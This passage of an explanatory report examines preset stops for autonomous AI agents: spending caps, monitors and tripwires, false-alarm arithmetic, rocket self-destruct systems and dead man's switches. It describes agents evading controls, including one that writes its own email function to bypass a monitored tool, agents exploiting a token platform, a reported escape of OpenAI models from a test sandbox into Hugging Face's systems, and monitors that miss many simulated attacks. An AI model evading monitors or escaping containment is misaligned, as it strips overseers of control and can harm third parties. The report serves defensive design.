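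The catalogue can't show how common overruns are. Khan chose projects partly because they had reports of this kind, included only those with at least 1,000 stars on GitHub, and could not see the private records of commercial products. As a check, Khan chose 20 projects by popularity alone and found relevant reports in 12 of them. Only one person read and classified those reports.

A second rater independently labelled the entries in the main catalogue. Khan measured the two raters' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was high, at 0.837, for labels that distinguish fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, feature requests and maintainers' statements. However, the figure of 63 is best treated as approximate, because it comes from Khan's own grouping, which doesn't correspond exactly to these labels, and readers can't reproduce it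 by filtering the published labels.

The raters agreed much less about what had caused each problem, with a kappa of 0.44, so the breakdown by cause is rougher still. Retry loops are the largest group, with 27 of the 110 entries. In 22 entries the main problem was that users couldn't properly see their costs, and in 13 the text sent to the model kept growing. Another 12 concern frameworks with no working overall budget, and 11 concern sub-agents that overspent a shared budget. The remaining 25 involve storage, settings that the software silently ignored, and images or other media. In one extreme case, a component meant to observe an agent used up to two million tokens in a single call, which no check between calls could have prevented.

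The largest loss in the catalogue, about $2,150 by one user, is less than a twentieth of the famous bill. Developers often fixed these bugs within a day or two, but only after someone had lost money.

Khan also tested existing safeguards on a retry loop from the catalogue. Five common set-ups exceeded the spending cap in all 30 runs. Three counted only steps, which vary in price. The other two counted dollars but checked the total after each call, so they did not block the call that exceeded the cap.

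Khan's own program reserves the highest likely cost of a call before making it, refuses the call if the remaining budget is too small, and afterwards returns any unused amount to the budget. Both this program and a four-line counter that used the same cost estimates stayed within the cap every time, which shows that the reservation is what keeps spending within the cap.

Khan's default estimate reserves in advance four to six times what calls actually cost, so an agent may stop with much of its budget unspent. More seriously, the guarantee doesn't cover reasoning models, which write long hidden drafts before answering. According to Khan, providers bill for these drafts, and the usual limit on output length doesn't bound them. This exception is large because the strongest models now work this way.

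### Ten sub-agents and the same $100

The problem of two simultaneous payments grows when an agent delegates. Suppose a parent agent has $100 left and starts ten sub-agents, each with a $90 purchase to make. All ten check the balance at once, find $100 and go ahead. Together they commit $900, although each obeyed the cap.

Khan reproduced this race with three sub-agents and a cap of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. Each sub-agent made one model call costing 23 units, so the three calls cost 69. In the careless version, a sub-agent checked the shared balance before its call and recorded the cost afterwards. All three passed the check before any had recorded a cost, and the program overspent in all 30 runs. The disciplined versions did not overspend in any run.

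A lock can impose that discipline by letting only one sub-agent at a time check the balance and reserve money. In the example, one sub-agent would reserve $90, leaving $10 in the budget for the other nine to share. Alternatively, the parent can divide the budget before the sub-agents start, as the conservation law in Agent Contracts requires. Each of the ten would then have $10, and none could make the $90 purchase.

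Reserving units under a lock and dividing the cap into shares can both refuse work that would have fitted. Khan's program reserved 31 units for each 23-unit call, so with a lock and a cap of 60 it allowed only one call, although two would have fitted. When it divided the 60 units into three shares of 20, none of the sub-agents could run. With a cap of 100, each share rose to 33 and all three ran.

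The score of 30 to nothing is weaker statistical evidence than it looks. Khan set the model to give nearly identical answers every time, so the 30 runs repeat one demonstration, and the careless version is safe whenever the cap exceeds the cost of three calls. One of the disciplined versions, written with a lock in the programming language Rust, used a shorter prompt that cost only one unit per call, so it could not have overspent anyway. It is still clear how the overspending happens, and a correct lock prevents it.

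Rust also helps protect against programmers who forget the lock. Its compiler can treat a budget as an object with one owner and reject any program that copies it or uses it again after dividing it. Khan wrote the careless version in Rust in three ways, and the compiler rejected all of them. This protection works only within a single program. Sub-agents on different machines need a shared service that grants reservations, and Khan recommends a distributed quota system for this.

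### Agents that earn their keep

The simplest lifetime cap is a wallet that nobody refills. An agent that starts with $1,000, earns nothing and can't borrow will spend at most $1,000. Once the agent has an income, its spending no longer has a fixed limit, though it could still go broke.

That possibility can be small. Suppose the agent starts with a balance B, and its daily profits are independent of one another, with a mean m above zero and a standard deviation s. The chance that it ever goes broke is about

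e^(−2mB/s²).

To see why, let W be the agent's current balance and consider e^(−rW), for some number r. If profits are roughly normally distributed, each day multiplies the expected value of this quantity by e^(−rm + r²s²/2). That factor is 1 when r = 2m/s², so with this r the expected value stays at its starting level, e^(−rB). In the long run the agent either goes broke, which makes the quantity 1, or grows so rich that the quantity is close to 0. The expected value is then the probability of going broke, so that probability is e^(−rB).

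An agent that starts with B = $1,000 and earns m = $10 a day on average, with a standard deviation of s = $100, has an e^(−2) chance of ever going broke, or about 14 per cent. Doubling the starting balance reduces the chance to under 2 per cent. An agent that loses money on average will eventually go broke, and one that starts with $1,000 and loses an average of $10 a day lasts about 100 days on average.

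Insolvency therefore removes unprofitable agents but not harmful ones that make money. Suppose the agent in the example, which only insolvency can end, starts defrauding people and raises its mean profit from $10 to $50 a day. Its chance of ever going broke falls from about one in seven to one in 22,000.

The formula assumes that the agent keeps its profits. If its owners withdraw everything above $1,000, bankruptcy becomes certain, and in the example it takes less than a year on average. A designer who wants a more predictable end can cap the agent's lifetime spending, regardless of its income. An agent that spends $20 a day on computing would reach a cap of $7,300 after a year, and a busier agent would reach it sooner.

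Agents on Spore.fun, the platform where agents issue their own tokens, rent the computing they run on, and Phala, the company behind the platform, says that profitability decides which of them survive. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), an agent can produce two child agents once the total value of its tokens reaches $500,000, and its token holders vote on what the children will be like. Phala says that failed agents destroy themselves, whereas a developer told Hu and colleagues that the server stops running them under the two-week rule.

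Either way, the test is financial. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* predicts that this competition will refine ideas by eliminating weak performers. That will happen only if traders pay for good ideas, but hype or deception can also raise a token's price. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) cites a study of Spore.fun that documented agents opportunistically exploiting the platform's mechanics.

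Bankruptcy may not stop an agent permanently. Hu and Fangting point out that an on-chain agent that can't pay for its next transaction is only frozen, and anyone can revive it by topping up its wallet, even decades later. Their paper is a work of speculative design, mostly about agents whose owners have died, but the mechanism relies on ordinary features of blockchains. Anyone can send money to a blockchain address without the recipient's consent, and an empty wallet still has a working key. If the agent's code and memory also survive, it resumes where it left off. Reviving it may cost only a few dollars, and the person who does so may be a stranger who finds its activity useful.

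### Money spent and harm done

Even a cap that works perfectly limits only the money that passes through the enforcer, and the harm an agent does can be far larger than that amount. Deleting a company's database or publishing a stolen password costs almost nothing. In Khan's delegation test, a model call cost $0.00023. At that price, a $100 budget pays for more than 400,000 calls, each of which could write a fraudulent email.

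An agent can also commit its owner to losses without spending anything at the time, by borrowing or by authorising someone else to withdraw money later. In AESP, freezing an agent doesn't cancel withdrawals it has already authorised. Wang's planned test includes about 50 attacks in which every payment passes every check, such as a burst of payments that uses up the day's allowance in minutes.

A cap limits harm more closely when it counts the actions that cause the harm. Agent Contracts allows limits on any countable resource, and a limit of 20 emails a day restrains a fraudulent agent far more than a limit of $100. A list of approved recipients, like the one in AESP, prevents a hijacked agent from sending money to a thief's address, whatever the amount. But choosing such limits takes the same guesswork as writing a tripwire.

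## Behavioural tripwires

A tripwire stops an agent when it does something forbidden, so it can catch harm that spending caps and expiry dates miss. But the designer has to describe the forbidden behaviour precisely enough for a program to recognise it, which is impossible for some rules, even clear ones.

### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules a program can enforce if it can only watch another program and halt it. Such a monitor checks each step before the other program takes it, and either allows the step or ends the run. It has no information about later steps, or about what the other program would have done in other circumstances.

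Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some specified bad thing never happens. A run that breaks such a rule does so at a definite moment, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo the breach. More formally, let Γ be the set of all runs that obey the rule. Γ is a safety property if, for every run σ outside Γ, there is a number of steps i such that

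σ[..i]τ is outside Γ for every τ,

where σ[..i] means the first i steps of σ, and τ is any way of continuing from there. A monitor that halts the program at that point never ends a run that could still have obeyed the rule.

Suppose an agent must never email anyone outside the company after opening the customer database. This rule is a safety property, close to one of Schneider's examples. The monitor only has to record whether the agent has opened the database. If it has, the monitor halts the agent when it next tries to send an outside email.

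A rule that every paying customer must eventually receive the goods is not a safety property. However long a customer has waited, the agent might still deliver tomorrow, so the record never shows a definite breach. With a deadline of a week, the monitor can detect a late delivery, but halting the agent won't get the goods to the customer. Schneider points out that no monitor can prevent the breach of a deadline measured in seconds, because time keeps passing after the program stops. An enforcer that could hold the customer's payment until delivery, as well as halt the agent, would do better.

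Other rules depend on runs that never happened. Suppose an agent that settles disputes must not favour its developer's friends, and it rules for one of them. This was favouritism only if the agent would have ruled against a stranger with the same case, and the record contains no such ruling. Schneider's example is information flow, meaning what an observer can infer about a secret from a program's output. An agent that posts "sell" has leaked something about its client's plans only if different plans would have made it post something else, such as "buy".

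A designer can often replace such a rule with a stricter one that a monitor can enforce, but the stricter rule makes the agent less useful. For example, if the agent is forbidden to post after learning the client's plans, its posts can't reveal them, but it can't post anything harmless either.

Even an enforceable rule works only if the monitor covers every way of breaking it. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them deep inside it, and that the monitor has to recognise them all. The monitor must also run where the program it watches can't alter it. Both conditions are hard to meet with an agent that can write code. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that bypasses the email tool its operator monitors by writing its own function for sending email.

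Kaptein and colleagues propose judging each action in light of the agent's path, meaning everything it has done so far in the task. Their policies take as inputs the agent's identity, its path, its proposed next action and the state of the organisation. Reading a database is harmless, but emailing an outsider afterwards may be data theft. Ordinary access controls can't catch this, because they allow or forbid each kind of action regardless of what came before. An instruction in the prompt makes the bad sequence less likely but can't prevent it.

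The state of the organisation matters because two agents can break a rule together. Kaptein and colleagues imagine a bank that must keep its advisers' confidential information away from its traders. An advisory agent that has read about a pending deal might hand a task to a trading agent. Each may be acting within its permissions, so only a monitor that covers both will detect the problem.

These policies depend only on the past and the proposed next step, so Schneider's limits apply to them too. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Its main departure from Schneider is that a policy returns the probability that an action breaks the rule, rather than a yes or no. Probabilities suit agents because judging whether an email is fraudulent, for example, often takes interpretation. But someone must then choose the probability at which the agent stops, and any useful threshold will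 sometimes stop an agent that has done nothing wrong.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even a tiny rate of error adds up when a monitor runs constantly. Suppose that it checks an agent once a second, and that each check has a one-in-a-million chance of firing on innocent behaviour. Seven days contain 604,800 seconds, so the chance of a wrongful kill within the week is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^604,800 ≈ 45%.

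Now suppose the agent fails in 1% of weeks and the tripwire catches 90% of those failures. Warranted kills then happen in 0.9% of weeks and wrongful ones in about 45%, so about 2% of all kills are warranted. For half the kills to be warranted, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 66 million checks.

An operator who can stop an agent manually can tolerate many false alarms for each real one, because a person reviews every alarm and dismisses most of them. A preset stop takes effect without review, and if the agent's keys exist only inside its enclave, a mistaken shutdown may make any money it holds inaccessible.

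Checking less often reduces the risk of a wrongful kill, and it suits agents that act only occasionally. An agent that posts every half hour, as TEE_HEE did, makes 336 posts a week. A monitor that checks each post, with the same one-in-a-million error rate, has a 0.03% chance of wrongly killing the agent that week.

The 45% figure also assumes that false alarms are independent. In practice they probably come in bursts, because the cause, such as an unusual but legitimate task, is still there a second later. If the same number of false alarms came in bursts of sixty, a burst would occur in only about 1% of weeks. The average error rate is therefore not enough to predict how long an innocent agent will survive.

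### Waiting for confirmation

Requiring several alarms in a row before killing an agent can reduce wrongful kills. If a monitor checks once a second, gives a false alarm on one check in a thousand, and must raise three alarms in a row, it will kill an agent that is working properly in only about 0.06% of weeks, assuming false alarms are independent. The requirement also gives a failing agent at least two more seconds to do damage, and longer if some checks miss the failure.

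Even a two-second delay can be too long, because some harm takes a single step. An agent that publishes a private key does so once, and a monitor that needs two more alarms before it triggers may never get them. Persistence also filters out a burst of false alarms only if the required run is longer than the burst, and a longer run increases the delay.

Another way is to require two monitors to agree before stopping the agent. If their errors are independent, two monitors that each raise a false alarm once in a million checks will do so together once in a trillion. But if each catches 90% of failures, they agree on only 81%, and the agent keeps running until the slower monitor finishes. A designer who cares more about missed failures can stop the agent when either monitor fires, which catches 99% of failures but raises the weekly chance of a wrongful kill from 45% to 70%.

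Real monitors are rarely independent. Two language models checking the same transcript may well make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than multiplying their error rates would suggest. Combining different kinds of evidence, such as the transcript and network logs, should help more than adding another model to check the transcript.

The response can also come in stages. Suppose an alarm only freezes the agent's wallet and outgoing messages for ten minutes, while a slower, more careful program reads the full record and kills the agent only if it confirms the alarm. If this program confirms 1% of false alarms and 95% of real failures, then with the original monitor, the share of weeks with a wrongful kill falls from 45% to about 0.6%, and the share of kills that are warranted rises from 2% to about 59%.

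A well-behaved agent loses about six minutes a week to needless freezes. A misbehaving one runs for up to ten minutes longer than it would under an immediate kill, though it can't spend money or send messages in that time. Whether this is safe depends on which actions the freeze still allows, since an agent that can delete files could do so during those ten minutes.

### Checks that pass anything

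A missed failure is harder to notice than a false alarm because nothing happens. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) studied this problem in software that decides whether an agent has finished its task. The agent keeps trying until a separate check, called a gate, accepts its work or the budget runs out. A gate approves work rather than killing agents, but when it accepts bad work it has missed a failure, just like a tripwire that fails to fire.

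They describe two defects that can make a strict-looking check pass anything. The first is vacuity, where the check passes because the thing it should examine isn't there. An agent whose work must contain no errors can pass a vacuous check by deleting the work. In one case, a check meant to catch invented legal citations searched only for citations that resembled those on its list of real ones. It accepted an invented case from an unknown series of law reports because it never examined that citation. A tripwire that fires on suspicious log entries has the same defect if it doesn't fire when the log is missing.

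In self-attestation, the object exists and the criterion is strict, but the party being examined supplies the value. A tripwire on spending would have this defect if it relied on the agent's own report of how much it had spent. The figure should instead come from a source the agent can't control, such as the balance on a blockchain. The fix for a vacuous check is to treat a missing object as a failure.

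Bhardwaj and colleagues looked for defective gates by deliberately damaging sound work and checking whether the gates still accepted it. They tested 57 agent tasks from their own catalogue this way and found 47 defective gates, all in code that had already shipped and passed review. After repairs, the gates rejected all 209 damaged versions in the test.

That result was inflated, because the same kinds of damage had guided the repairs to the gates. When Bhardwaj and colleagues left the gates unchanged and damaged the work in new ways, the gates accepted 23.3% of the damaged versions. A tripwire may likewise catch every failure its designer tried and still miss many others. Bhardwaj and colleagues stress that the 23.3% rate applies only to these gates, and they did not test any other agent framework.

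The method also can't detect self-attestation, because it damages only the agent's work, not the checking software. In a later review, AI auditors that had not written the code found three cases. In one, the record of which gate had run came from the gate itself.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also found six places in their own project where they had declared a limit that nothing enforced. Such gaps are especially dangerous for preset stops, because attestation certifies a program even if nothing enforces its declared limits.

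False alarms accumulate when a check is repeated, but a tripwire that ignores missing logs will ignore them every time it runs. Anthropic figures in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* suggest that monitors built on language models have a similar weakness. Over ten trials, Anthropic's monitoring never caught 20 of the 40 simulated attacks, and it caught only eight of the 40 every time. If each trial had been an independent coin toss, only about one attack in a thousand would have escaped all ten. A tripwire with a 90% catch rate may therefore catch nine kinds of failure reliably and never catch a tenth.

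### Rockets that destroy themselves

The most developed preset stop is the system that destroys a rocket when it goes off course. Large rockets carry explosives for this purpose. For decades an officer on the ground watched the flight and sent the command to destroy the rocket, but in an autonomous flight safety system a computer on board decides whether to detonate the explosives.

Engineers write the rules for each flight in advance and load them into the computer in a file called the mission data load. A typical rule sets a boundary that falling debris must not cross. During the flight, the computer uses the rocket's position and velocity to calculate where the rocket would land if its engines stopped, and triggers the explosives if that point crosses the boundary.

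A mistake in the file could destroy a healthy rocket or leave a dangerous one flying, so the file needs testing as much as the software does. Vandenberg Space Force Base's *Flight Termination System*, a page of guidance for launch companies, includes a timetable for validating the mission data and a template of test cases. Before launch, engineers can run the rules against simulated good and bad flights and compare the computer's decisions with the correct ones.

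In 2017, a SpaceX Falcon 9 became the first rocket to fly from Cape Canaveral without a person ready to press the button that ends the flight, according to O'Callaghan in *Aerospace America*. A person takes three to five seconds to make that decision, while the computer takes milliseconds. The computer also keeps working when the rocket is over the horizon and out of range of ground stations.

In January 2025, SpaceX lost contact with a Starship that had not yet broken any of its destruct rules. The safety system later triggered by itself, and the ship broke up about three minutes after the loss of contact, according to the company's account in SatNews (2025). If the system had depended on a command from the ground, it might not have received one.

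People may also decide not to act. In 1996 a Chinese Long March 3B rocket drifted off course just after lift-off and crashed near a village. The government reported six deaths, but independent reports suggest hundreds. Wayne Eleazer, a retired American air force officer, told O'Callaghan that the Chinese chose not to use the rocket's termination system because they feared hitting valuable buildings near the launch site.

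In November 2019 General John Raymond, soon to be the first head of the Space Force, signed a memorandum requiring companies that launch from the American military's Eastern and Western Ranges, in Florida and California, to switch to autonomous termination systems by 1 October 2025. Defense Daily reported that United Launch Alliance, whose older Delta and Atlas rockets had no such system, planned to have one on its new Vulcan rocket before the deadline. In December 2025 Marzolf (2025) described autonomous termination as standard equipment on American space launches.

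### Starship's 40 seconds

A preset stop can trigger correctly and still fail, as happened on the first flight of the full Starship rocket on 20 April 2023. After the rocket left its planned path and began to tumble, the onboard system automatically issued the destruct command. SpaceX said all the detonators fired, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up.

In its September letter closing the Starship investigation, the Federal Aviation Administration (2023), which licenses the launches, recorded an "unexpected delay" between the safety system's activation and the vehicle's break-up. Early reports had not mentioned the delay. SpacePolicyOnline's *Starship Lifts Off, But Ends in a RUD* (2023) quoted an FAA statement that SpaceX had reported the system "activated as intended". The investigation's 63 corrective actions included further analysis and testing of the system.

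Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the explosives took far too long to rupture the tanks and the rocket needed a much longer detonation cord. He thought the denser air lower down had probably helped destroy the rocket. Charlie Garcia, an engineer at another space company who studied the video frame by frame, also concluded that the charge was too weak for such a large rocket. The debris fell into the Gulf of Mexico and hurt nobody, but the same delay just after lift-off could have sent an intact rocket into a populated area.

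Three of the four parts of a preset stop worked (the measurement, the threshold and the enforcer), but the action failed. A test that checked only whether the detonators fired would have missed the fault. The equivalent mistake with a software agent would be to check that the kill command ran but not that the agent can no longer act. For example, a program may revoke an agent's password but leave open a session that the agent has already logged into.

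### Why a flight path is easier to bound than behaviour

A rocket's designers can describe its dangerous failures with very few numbers. They can calculate where it could land from its position and velocity, and they know where people live. A rocket that crosses the boundary is in breach whatever it does next, so the rule against crossing it is a safety property in Schneider's sense.

The rule also applies regardless of what went wrong. A rocket heading towards a town crosses the same boundary whether the cause is a broken engine or a programming error. In this respect, the rule works more like a general limit than like most tripwires.

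An agent has no physical position that a monitor could use to calculate future harm. An email that promises investors a return may be honest or fraudulent depending on facts outside the email. An agent that can write programs can also act in ways that nobody listed in advance. A monitor therefore has to interpret what the agent is doing, which brings back both false alarms and blind spots.

Rocket flights are also short. A monitor that checks once a second makes 600 checks in ten minutes, so a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm per check gives a 0.06% chance of destroying a healthy rocket. Over a week, the same monitor would kill almost half of all healthy agents. On a rocket without a crew, a missed kill is also clearly worse than a wrongful one, since it may kill people while a wrongful kill destroys only the vehicle. If an agent holds other people's savings, either error could ruin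 the savers.

A limit on where an agent's money and data may go is the closest software equivalent to a boundary on a map. AESP's list of approved recipients is one example, and a monitor could check network connections against a similar list without judging why the agent is making them. Such a rule misses harm done within these limits, such as a lie to an approved customer, but it produces few false alarms if the list is complete.

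### OpenAI's plan for automatic shutdown

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment during a security evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring and is working towards automatic stops.

OpenAI already monitors its models in stages, according to its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass possible problems to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning they can read. Because the detectors use little compute and the investigators run only when needed, the overhead is roughly 20% of the computing that OpenAI monitors.

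The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something worrying. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which is sensible when the danger may be severe. But a person still has to stop the agent, which could keep working for about an hour even if everybody met these targets.

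Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Such a shutdown would be a preset stop if OpenAI fixed the conditions before each run. False alarms would be less of a problem than with an agent that has no operator, because staff could examine an interrupted evaluation and restart it.

OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the monitoring would catch the next incident, since OpenAI expanded it after learning what had happened in this one. Similarly, the gates in *Bounded Loops* did well against the kinds of damage that had guided their repair.

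The technical report also describes a more limited automatic stop, which OpenAI is still building. It will end the evaluation if the monitoring system pages staff and nobody responds within a short time.

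## Dead man's switches

A dead man's switch fires when a person's regular check-ins, called heartbeats, stop arriving, whatever the agent is doing at the time. Expiry dates, caps and tripwires do not detect whether anyone is still responsible for the agent, and an owner can die, lose a key or lose interest without the agent behaving any differently. The automatic stop that OpenAI is building has a different trigger, firing when nobody answers an alarm.

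A typical design has five steps:

1. Every day the enforcer issues a new random number. The person signs it with a private key and sends it back.
2. The enforcer checks the signature against a public key in its code, and checks that the number is the latest one.
3. If both checks pass, the enforcer resets its timer to the full period.
4. If the timer runs out, a grace period begins. The enforcer sends warnings and the agent takes on no new work, but a valid heartbeat still resets the timer.
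5. If the grace period also passes in silence, the enforcer stops the agent and ignores any later heartbeat.

As with signed time, the random number prevents the machine's owner from replaying an old message. Numbering the heartbeats would do that too, but the person signing them could still sign a year's worth in advance and leave a script to send one a day. Random numbers prevent this because nobody can sign them before they are generated. A script that holds the key can still sign each number as it arrives, so a heartbeat proves only that something with the key is running. Like an expiry date, the timer also needs a clock that the machine's owner can't pause.

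Some agent software uses "heartbeat" to mean a signal that wakes the agent. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) describes OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents, whose heartbeat wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default so that it can work without being asked. This signal would continue after the owner's death.

### Leases

Computer scientists worked out the logic of such timers in the 1980s to manage copies of shared files. In *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989), computers on a network keep local copies of files from a central server. The server can't safely change a file while another computer still relies on an old copy, so it first requests that computer's approval, which will never come if the computer has crashed.

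A lease is a right that lapses after a fixed term unless the holder renews it. If a computer with a ten-second lease on some data goes silent, the server waits until the ten seconds are up and then changes the data. The right ends even if the two machines can't reach each other. Similarly, an operator who has lost contact with an agent can wait for its timeout to pass, then launch a replacement on the same accounts without the two agents interfering with each other.

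This works only if the clocks roughly agree, so Gray and Cheriton shorten the term at the holder's end. If the server grants a term of t_s, the holder can rely on it for

t_c = max(0, t_s − m − ε),

where m is the time the message takes to arrive and ε is an allowance for clock error. With a minute for delivery and five minutes for the clocks, a 24-hour lease lasts an agent 23 hours and 54 minutes. Only some clock errors are dangerous. If the holder's clock runs slow or the server's runs fast, the holder may keep using a right that the server thinks has ended. The opposite errors only cause unnecessary renewals.

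Using measurements from a working system, Gray and Cheriton calculated that ten-second leases would put a load on the server within 5 per cent of that from leases that never expire. But machines renewed those leases. A person can't renew a lease 8,640 times a day, so a human heartbeat needs a much longer term, which causes most of the difficulties below.

Recent designs for agents apply leases to individual permissions. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), every permission has an expiry time, and an agent that needs one for longer must have it renewed at intervals, with each renewal logged. An agent that passes a permission to a sub-agent can shorten the time left on it but not extend it. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a protocol by Deochake and colleagues in which a sub-agent's authority lapses within a fixed period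 after its parent goes silent.

Heartbeat timeouts work best combined with a rule that no sub-agent's permission can outlast its parent's. Suppose a person sends heartbeats to an agent, which sends its own to a sub-agent, which sends its own to another, and each agent stops after a day without one. If each agent's timer starts only when the agent above it stops, the last agent can keep running for three days after the person's last heartbeat. With the rule, all three agents' permissions expire within a day.

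A lease can also expire after an agent has used its authority a set number of times, as in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026). Such a lease needs no clock, but the agent could use up its allowance in a minute, or sit idle for five years and then act on instructions that no longer make sense. The paper notes that a lease can limit both uses and time.

### Order-cancelling timers on crypto exchanges

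Crypto exchanges already offer dead man's switches to trading programs. A program that loses its connection can't cancel its open orders when prices move, so it may end up buying at an outdated price. Kraken's *Cancel on Disconnect* describes a switch that the program sets by sending a request with a timeout in seconds. This starts a countdown at the exchange, and each further request restarts it. If the countdown reaches zero, the exchange cancels all the program's orders.

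Kraken recommends a 60-second timeout and a request every 15 to 30 seconds, so that orders survive a brief disconnection. For its futures market, Kraken's *Dead man's switch* gives a narrower interval of 15 to 20 seconds. BitMEX's *Cancel All Of Your Order(s) After a Specified Timeout* gives the example of a request every 15 seconds with a 60-second timeout. At that interval, two requests in a row can fail and the third can still reset the timer with 15 seconds left. If the third also fails, the next arrives just as the timer runs out. With 30 seconds between requests, the next one arrives that late after only one failure.

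The exchange is a good place to run the switch because a broken program can't interfere with it there. Kraken answers each heartbeat with the time at which it will cancel the program's orders, so the program can tell whether its heartbeats are getting through.

Once the timer has fired, it stays off until a new request restarts it, so a program that reconnects and places new orders without sending that request has no protection. Downtime at the exchange also triggers the timer. Kraken advises disabling it before scheduled maintenance, so somebody has to remember to enable it again afterwards.

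These timers protect against a lost connection, but not against a program that malfunctions while still connected. The trading program sends its own heartbeats, so it can keep its orders open all day while making ruinous trades. A dead man's switch for an agent therefore has to depend on a key that the agent can't use.

### Three misses in a row

Suppose a person sends a heartbeat every day and has a 1% chance of missing each one, and the agent stops after three misses in a row, with no grace period. If misses are independent, the chance of missing any given three in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million, so the agent would stop by accident about once in 2,800 years. But if the person dies just after sending a heartbeat, the agent may run unattended for three days.

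On these figures, the switch doesn't need to wait for three misses. Stopping the agent after two would cause an accidental stop about once in 28 years and leave the agent unattended for only two days. Stopping it after one would cause an accidental stop every 100 days on average.

But misses aren't independent. Someone who is too ill to check in on Monday will probably still be ill on Tuesday, and a traveller may have no connection for a week. Suppose the person still misses 1% of heartbeats overall, but half of all misses are followed by another the next day. The chance of missing three given days in a row rises from one in a million to 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 400, and the agent stops by accident about once every two years.

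Waiting longer also helps much less when misses cluster like this. Each extra day only halves the rate of accidental stops, whereas it would make them about a hundred times rarer if misses were independent. To get accidental stops down to about one in 35 years, the designer has to wait for seven misses, which lets the agent run unattended for a week.

Outages also cause clusters of shutdowns. If a hundred agents receive their heartbeats through the same relay, a four-day relay outage will stop every agent with a three-day timeout, including those whose owners checked in on time.

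Letting people announce absences would stop the switch from triggering by accident during a planned holiday, though not during an unexpected illness. Kraken's timer accepts any timeout of less than a day, and an agent could similarly let a person choose how long a heartbeat lasts, such as two weeks, up to a maximum written into its code. The agent would be unattended for the whole holiday, so the maximum should depend on how much damage it could do in that time.

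### How soon could it hurt someone?

When ground equipment stops receiving tracking data from a rocket, the safety crew can't tell whether the rocket is still on course. American launch rules, as published by the FAA (2011), required engineers to work out a "data loss flight time" for each moment of the planned flight. This was the shortest time in which the rocket, with its engines firing, could go from normal flight to a position where its debris might reach a protected area. An earlier edition of the rules (FAA, 2008) required the crew to end the flight if the data did not return within that time.

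The calculation assumes the worst case, in which the rocket turned towards a town at the moment the data stopped. The result varies during the flight, because a rocket far out over the ocean needs longer to reach anyone. The rule no longer applies once the rocket is in orbit or can't hit a protected area.

The term was removed from the regulations on 10 March 2026, according to the FAA's *Legacy Regulations*. The current rules (FAA, 2021) are less prescriptive. They require launch companies to allow for lost data, and to end a flight if the tracking data is invalid and the rocket could go on to break a safety limit. The accompanying guidance, the FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021), keeps the countdown and accepts the old calculation as one way to set it.

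The guidance also acknowledges that a crew can infer little from a loss of data. A sensor may have dropped out for a moment, or the rocket may have already broken up, leaving nothing to destroy. Ending a healthy flight is also dangerous because wreckage can hit ships and aircraft, even over open ocean. The countdown should therefore last longer than the data gaps engineers expect. If the rocket is endangering a populated area when the data stops, the crew should wait to end the flight until a healthy rocket would have passed that area.

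The same principle gives an upper limit for an agent's timeout. Let L be the largest loss that the people affected could accept, r the fastest rate at which the agent could cause losses, and d the time that the stop itself takes. The timeout should be no longer than

L/r − d.

If an agent can spend at most $100 a day and its depositors could bear to lose $300, the longest the switch can wait for a heartbeat is just under three days. If there is no spending cap and one payment could empty the wallet, the longest wait is a few seconds, and no person can send heartbeats that often. A dead man's switch therefore protects against fast losses only when something else, such as a spending cap, slows the agent down.

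The limit can also be shorter than the sender's habits require. The person with clustered misses needs a seven-day timeout to make accidental stops rare, but the depositors can accept only three days. The designer could lower the cap to about $40 a day, find more people to send heartbeats, or accept an accidental stop every two years. As with the rocket, the right timeout changes while the agent is running. An agent that has just received a large deposit or a new permission may need a shorter timeout than it did the day before.

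### Rocket Lab's first Electron

On 25 May 2017, Rocket Lab launched its first Electron rocket from New Zealand. Four minutes into the flight, at an altitude of 224 km, the ground equipment that supplied tracking data to the safety officials lost contact with the rocket. The officials followed their standard procedure and ended the flight before the rocket reached orbit.

The rocket was working properly. Rocket Lab's review, reported by SpaceNews, found that a contractor had not switched on forward error correction in a device that turned radio signals into position data. Forward error correction adds redundant information to a signal so that the receiver can repair damaged parts. Without it, much of the position data was corrupt. The problem went away when engineers replayed the recorded signal through correctly configured equipment. The chief executive, Peter Beck, blamed "an incorrect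 tick box", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ground equipment problem marred Rocket Lab test flight in May, review says*.

This is the company's own account, though the FAA oversaw the investigation. People carried out the stop, but they were applying a rule fixed before launch, and an automatic system with the same rule and the same data would have done the same. The rule was sound because the officials couldn't know that the rocket was working properly, and waiting to find out might have put people at risk.

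Rocket Lab's own receivers had no comparable data loss and showed the rocket on its planned course. The FAA's rules at the time required two tracking sources before lift-off but only one verified source afterwards. If the countdown had begun only when both sets of equipment had lost track of the rocket, the flight would probably have continued.

This is a reason for an agent to accept heartbeats by several routes that don't share equipment, such as a direct connection and a blockchain transaction. It is also a reason to send receipts, as Kraken does. Without receipts, a person who signs every morning can't tell if a misconfigured relay is discarding the heartbeats, and may not discover the problem until the agent has shut down.

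### A live stop with a delay

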